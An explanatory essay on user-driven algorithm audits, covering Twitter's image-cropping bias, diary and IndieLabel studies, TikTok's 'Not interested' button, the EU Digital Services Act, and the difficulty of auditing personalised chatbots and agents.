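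An everyday audit typically begins when someone notices something odd. Other users form a shared hypothesis about it, test it informally and publicise the results to put pressure on the company. Nobody is in charge, and *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) points out that the people involved may not have a consistent goal.

The best-documented case concerns Twitter, which used to crop large photos to fit its previews. A model scored each part of a photo by how much it predicted people would look at it, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users reported that when a photo showed a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned person, Twitter kept the lighter-skinned one. *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues, 2022) describes how other users tested more photos and posted evidence for and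 against the pattern. News outlets also reported the story.

One user objected that a single example could not show a systematic bias. Another ran 92 trials with a standard set of face photos, which was a real improvement but still too small. The margin of error for 92 trials is:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 92) ≈ 0.10

That is about ten percentage points either way. If the model really picked the lighter-skinned face 54% of the time, a test of this size would usually fail to detect the bias. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 1,200 pairs.

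Repeating a striking example doesn't help much either. Twitter's software cropped a given photo the same way for everyone, so a hundred posts of the same photo amounted to one trial.

Twitter said in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) that users' feedback had led it to analyse its cropping model again. In *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), three of the company's employees, Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, sorted the feedback into three complaints.

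| Complaint | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crops favour lighter-skinned people | 10,000 random pairs of celebrity photos for each pairing of four race and gender groups | The model favoured white people over Black people, and women over men more strongly |
| Crops show women's bodies instead of their heads | 100 photos of women and 100 of men | At most three crops in 100 missed the head for either gender, because of things like jersey numbers and badges |
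| People cannot choose how Twitter crops their photos | None, since no fairness measure captures it | The researchers suggested dropping the automatic crop in favour of more user control |

The users were right about race, but in their public complaint they had missed the larger difference between men and women. The two biases also combined. The model selected a white woman over a Black man in 63.5% of pairs.

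The model's preference for white men over Black men reversed when the researchers scored each photo separately instead of placing two side by side. The user's 92 trials, which had plain white backgrounds, had also favoured Black faces. Yee and colleagues suggest that the model responds to contrast, so lighter skin stands out in the mostly dark celebrity photos and darker skin stands out against white. They call this explanation speculative and add that it would not excuse the disparity. Two careful users could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing different photos.

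The second complaint may have more merit than Twitter's test suggested. *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms* examined it by testing Twitter's, Google's and Apple's algorithms on full-body photos of people in front of logo-covered backdrops. If lettering attracts the crop, as Yee and colleagues found with jerseys, a logo beside someone's hips could pull the crop downwards. Such crops could therefore be much more common in photos from film premieres, even if they are rare among assorted celebrity photos.

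### What people find when someone asks them to look

The cropping audit happened spontaneously, so it cannot show what a typical group of users would find. DeVos and colleagues recruited 23 people aged 20 to 64 and deliberately included many from marginalised groups. The participants first searched Google Images for a librarian, a wedding, a beautiful woman and other subjects where the researchers expected biased results. They then looked for problems of their own choosing, and 22 of them kept a diary for 14 days.

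The diaries contained 160 reports of problems. Participants came across 74 of these problems in ordinary use and found the other 86 by searching for them. The researchers paid $5 for each of a participant's first six reports and nothing after that, but participants submitted just over seven on average.

Participants generally spotted the biases the researchers had expected and also named some the researchers hadn't anticipated, such as the lack of disabled people in wedding photos. Their own experiences influenced what they noticed. For example, a plus-size participant saw little variety in body size in pictures of a "group of people". This supports recruiting auditors with varied experience, as DeVos and colleagues recommend.

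It is less clear how many of the 160 reports described real faults, because only 84 gave any evidence or suggestion that an algorithm was involved. The study also did not have experts do the same task, so it cannot show how much they would have missed.

Some participants expected a bias, found little or no evidence of it and still concluded that they had been right. Others disagreed about the results for "beautiful woman". One thought they represented all races, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Seven participants treated search results as evidence about the world. One of them saw many women and few men in some results and guessed that the field was mostly female. Someone who reasons this way will have trouble noticing that the results are skewed.

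Discussion seemed to help. In workshops of three to five people, participants reviewed reports from the diaries, including one that YouTube kept recommending videos by and for male game developers. They asked questions that an expert would also ask: whether the person had turned on personalised ads or used a private window, and what they had searched for before.

Google Images is easier to audit than most feeds because it shows dozens of results together, which makes patterns visible. TikTok shows one video at a time, so a user would have to remember or count the videos they had seen.

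In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) tested IndieLabel, a tool that helps people check Perspective API, software that publishers use to flag toxic comments. Checking such a system normally means labelling thousands of comments by hand. With IndieLabel, a person rates about 20 comments, and the tool predicts how that person would rate the rest, using ratings that other people gave when the developers trained Perspective. It then shows where Perspective's ratings probably differ from the person's. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), a full audit takes about half an hour and produces a report for the developers.

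Seventeen people without technical training used IndieLabel to audit Perspective. They found faults that formal audits had already identified, which is good evidence that the method works. They also found that Perspective was too lenient towards veiled hate speech and too strict about slurs that marginalised groups had reclaimed, problems that had received less attention.

Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. More ratings would not resolve this disagreement, because the developer has to decide which standard to apply. A person's predicted ratings could also be wrong, so it matters that people choose the examples for their report themselves.

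Later tools are designed to make reports useful. Lam's *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* introduces a public version of IndieLabel that sends reports to a database of AI vulnerabilities. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a multi-week field study of another tool, WeAudit. Its users uncovered subtle failures, and AI practitioners found the reports actionable and were interested in using them in their regular evaluations. These results are encouraging, but practitioners may not act on reports they consider actionable.

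### Turning "TikTok forgets" into a test

The TikTok audit described earlier began with some users' folk theory that the "Not interested" button did not remember their preferences. Levi Kaplan, who co-wrote the study, told Northeastern Global News that this was "an empirical question". To answer it, the researchers had to decide what would count as forgetting, because the complaint could mean at least three things.

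| Version of the complaint | What would confirm it | What Kaplan and colleagues found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The button does nothing | Accounts that press it get as much of the topic as accounts that keep watching | The button reduced the topic |
| The objection wears off by itself | The topic returns even though the account only swipes past it | They did not test this |
| Watching again cancels the objection | An account that goes back to watching gets more of the topic than one that keeps objecting | This happened in some runs |

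The second version is probably closest to what most people mean by forgetting. It is also the slowest to test, because someone has to keep an account running for weeks without showing any interest in the topic.

Ordinary users could help test whether pressing "Not interested" reduces how often a topic appears. A thousand volunteers could each choose a topic they want less of. Researchers would randomly assign half of them to press the button on the next ten videos about it, while the rest swiped past those videos. Everyone would then swipe past the topic for a month. If the volunteers donated their viewing histories, researchers could compare how quickly the topic returned in each group. Some volunteers would give in and watch, but the histories would show this. Experts would still have to design the experiment, but the volunteers would contribute a month of real behaviour, which scripted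 accounts can only imitate.

Making a folk theory more precise can also make it less interesting to the people who held it. *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) notes that formal audits often serve regulators and society at large, while everyday audits serve users. Evidence of a measurable effect may be enough for a regulator, but it may not help a user who needs certain videos to stop appearing.

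### What one screen cannot show

A user sees only one feed and has nothing to compare it with. A topic can disappear from it for a while even if the user does nothing, as the coincidence calculation showed earlier. Creators likewise cannot tell whether a post's low view count is due to suppression by the platform, chance or a lack of interest.

To find out, the creator would need to know the post's score before and after any penalty. Only the platform has those scores, and even they would not show whether the original prediction was unfair to people like the creator.

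Pooling complaints can help, provided someone also counts the people who could have complained. Suppose that 300 creators from a minority group report a sudden loss of reach, along with 600 other creators. If the minority group has 100,000 creators and there are a million others, the rates are:

minority group: 300 / 100,000 = 3 per thousand

other creators: 600 / 1,000,000 = 0.6 per thousand

The smaller number of complaints represents a rate five times as high. But that difference doesn't prove suppression, because people who expect unfair treatment may be quicker to report it. DeVos and colleagues found it easier than they expected to recruit from marginalised groups, and suspected that the subject mattered more to people in those groups.

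*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) proposes a general system for this kind of pooling. It argues that individual reports can reveal harms, and that combining the reports makes it possible to act on them. Earlier user audits were mostly small case studies, and their organisers struggled to interpret the feedback and to get anyone to act on it.

A pooled system would also attract people with an agenda. In *How alt-tech users evaluate search engines*, Williams and Carley (2025) studied users of alternatives to mainstream social media. These users often audit search engines themselves, producing what Williams and Carley call "cause-advancing audits". Someone who has already decided which answer a search engine should give can test it thoroughly and learn only whether its results match that answer.

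### What European law adds

Users' complaints matter more when a company has a legal duty. The European Union's Digital Services Act imposes three duties that directly concern feeds.

| Article | What it requires | What it does not require |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | Platforms must not design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to choose freely | It does not cover practices that EU consumer or data protection law already governs |
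| 27 | Platforms must explain the main factors in their recommendations in plain language, along with any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch easily from the feed itself | Any particular option, or the exact weights |
| 38 | Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must offer a version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling | That a personalised feed do what the user asks |

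None of these articles specifies how well "Not interested" has to work. A case against the button would probably rely on Article 25, as Piotr Sapiezynski, another of the TikTok study's authors, has suggested. According to Northeastern Global News, TikTok's website describes the button only as a way for users to let the algorithm know what they no longer want to see, and TikTok could cite that description in its defense.

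Complaints are easier to make when users can see the whole fault, as a Dutch case shows. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights organisation, sued Meta because the feeds without profiling on Facebook and Instagram were hard to find, and because the apps went back to the profiled feed when a user moved to another section or reopened the app. On 2 October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice of feed easy to reach and to preserve it for users in the Netherlands. The penalty for failing to comply was €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Meta said it would appeal.

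Anyone could have discovered that fault by choosing a feed, closing the app and opening it again, without a second account, knowledge of the ranking weights or a statistical test. But it took an organisation with lawyers to obtain an order against it.

The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has moved more slowly. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who had been verified and because X obstructed researchers' access to public data. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive, citing endless scrolling, autoplay and the recommender system. The company can respond to a preliminary finding, which is not a ruling that it broke the law.

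The Act also requires platforms to let people report illegal content (Article 16). Sekwenz et al. (2025) interviewed legal and regulatory experts and walked through real interfaces to examine how usability and legal compliance interact in these reporting tools. Even a perfect reporting tool would not help most people who are unhappy with their feed, because the content they don't want, such as diet or wedding videos, is legal.

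Article 17 is more useful to creators who suspect shadowbanning. It requires platforms to give reasons when they demote someone's post for being illegal or breaking the rules. Platforms don't have to explain a low ranking based on a model's prediction that few people will like the post, so some creators will be as uncertain as before.

### Chatbots and agents

The cropping audit was possible because strangers could repeat each other's tests. If one user posted a photo, anyone else could upload it and get the same crop. But a chatbot that remembers its users may give two people different answers to the same question, and neither can easily tell whether the difference comes from its memory, chance or an update.

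*Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits can miss harms that emerge from the way people interact with such systems. For example, if someone mentions their weight in passing every few weeks, a chatbot might gradually bring dieting into more of its answers. Each answer might look harmless to an auditor who saw it alone. Audits by users might miss this harm too, because they tend to find harms that people feel and can report, and this person might never feel that anything was wrong.

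*MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system in which members of a community donate real chatbot conversations and record what they were trying to do and how it turned out. These notes help because an outsider cannot always tell from a transcript whether an answer was useful. But chatbot conversations can reveal far more about donors than a list of videos they have watched, so donors may withhold the exchanges that matter most.

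*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* identifies two further difficulties with systems that generate text or images. No fixed group of auditors can cover everything people might type. Auditors may also have to invent harmful material to test these systems, which is more of a burden than reviewing existing material.

There is much less evidence on what people believe about chatbots' memory than on what they believe about feeds, but some of the same mistakes seem likely. A person might assume that deleting a conversation also deletes what the chatbot learned from it, which could be wrong if the company stores that information separately. A good study would ask people to predict what their chatbot will remember after they delete something, then check their predictions. Unlike a survey about trust or privacy, this would measure whether their mental models are accurate.

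Personal agents, which act for the user, are harder for users to check. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel sees the booking but may never see the hotels it rejected, just as a feed doesn't show the posts it left out. To learn whether their name or address affected the choice, they would need to run a second agent with the same instructions but different personal details.

*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) makes a start by asking crowdworkers which cases of bias in agents' decisions should take priority, and how they interpret differences between social groups. The paper warns that participants in such exercises can reason from folk theories and often disagree. Crowdworkers also have a much easier task than ordinary users, who must first suspect a problem before they can judge it. Little research has tested whether people notice when their own agent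 serves them badly.

### Who should do the work

The case for involving ordinary users in oversight is that they encounter problems nobody at the company thought to look for. Large technology companies have begun to include outside users in audits for this reason. Publicity can also lead companies to fix problems. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* describes how vendors improved their face analysis systems after being named in an audit. However, researchers ran that audit, so it is better evidence for naming companies than for relying on laypeople.

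The objection is that Twitter could have done the work itself. It needed only its own model and public photos of celebrities to test the cropping complaint, and it could have run the same test before releasing the model. Users supplied only the idea, but Twitter had lacked that idea, or at least had not found it urgent enough to act on. Both sides can therefore cite the case.

Oversight by ordinary users can also put most of the work on the people the system already treats worst. DeVos and colleagues suggest that people who have experienced racial bias may be the most useful auditors for finding more of it. These people probably would find the most, but they would have to spend their time looking for material that demeans them. The researchers paid their participants, whereas someone who complains on social media is unpaid and may attract abuse.

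A report also doesn't necessarily protect the person who makes it. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* points out that user audits often aim to produce technical recommendations for developers rather than prevent harm as it occurs. One participant in DeVos and colleagues' study said that reports to Facebook and Instagram don't "go anywhere". Another wanted to send the group's findings to a news agency, because developers might ignore a fault that made money. Michelle Lam, who led the IndieLabel study, told Stanford HAI that when a company refuses to cooperate, outside auditors have to rely on public pressure.

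A fairer division of the work would ask users only to report what they notice, which they are good at. They should not have to prove why something happened, since the evidence is usually on the company's servers. Once enough credible reports point to the same fault, the company should have to test for it and publish its method and results. Twitter did roughly this with the cropping model about eight months after the first complaints, and released its code so that others could repeat the analysis.
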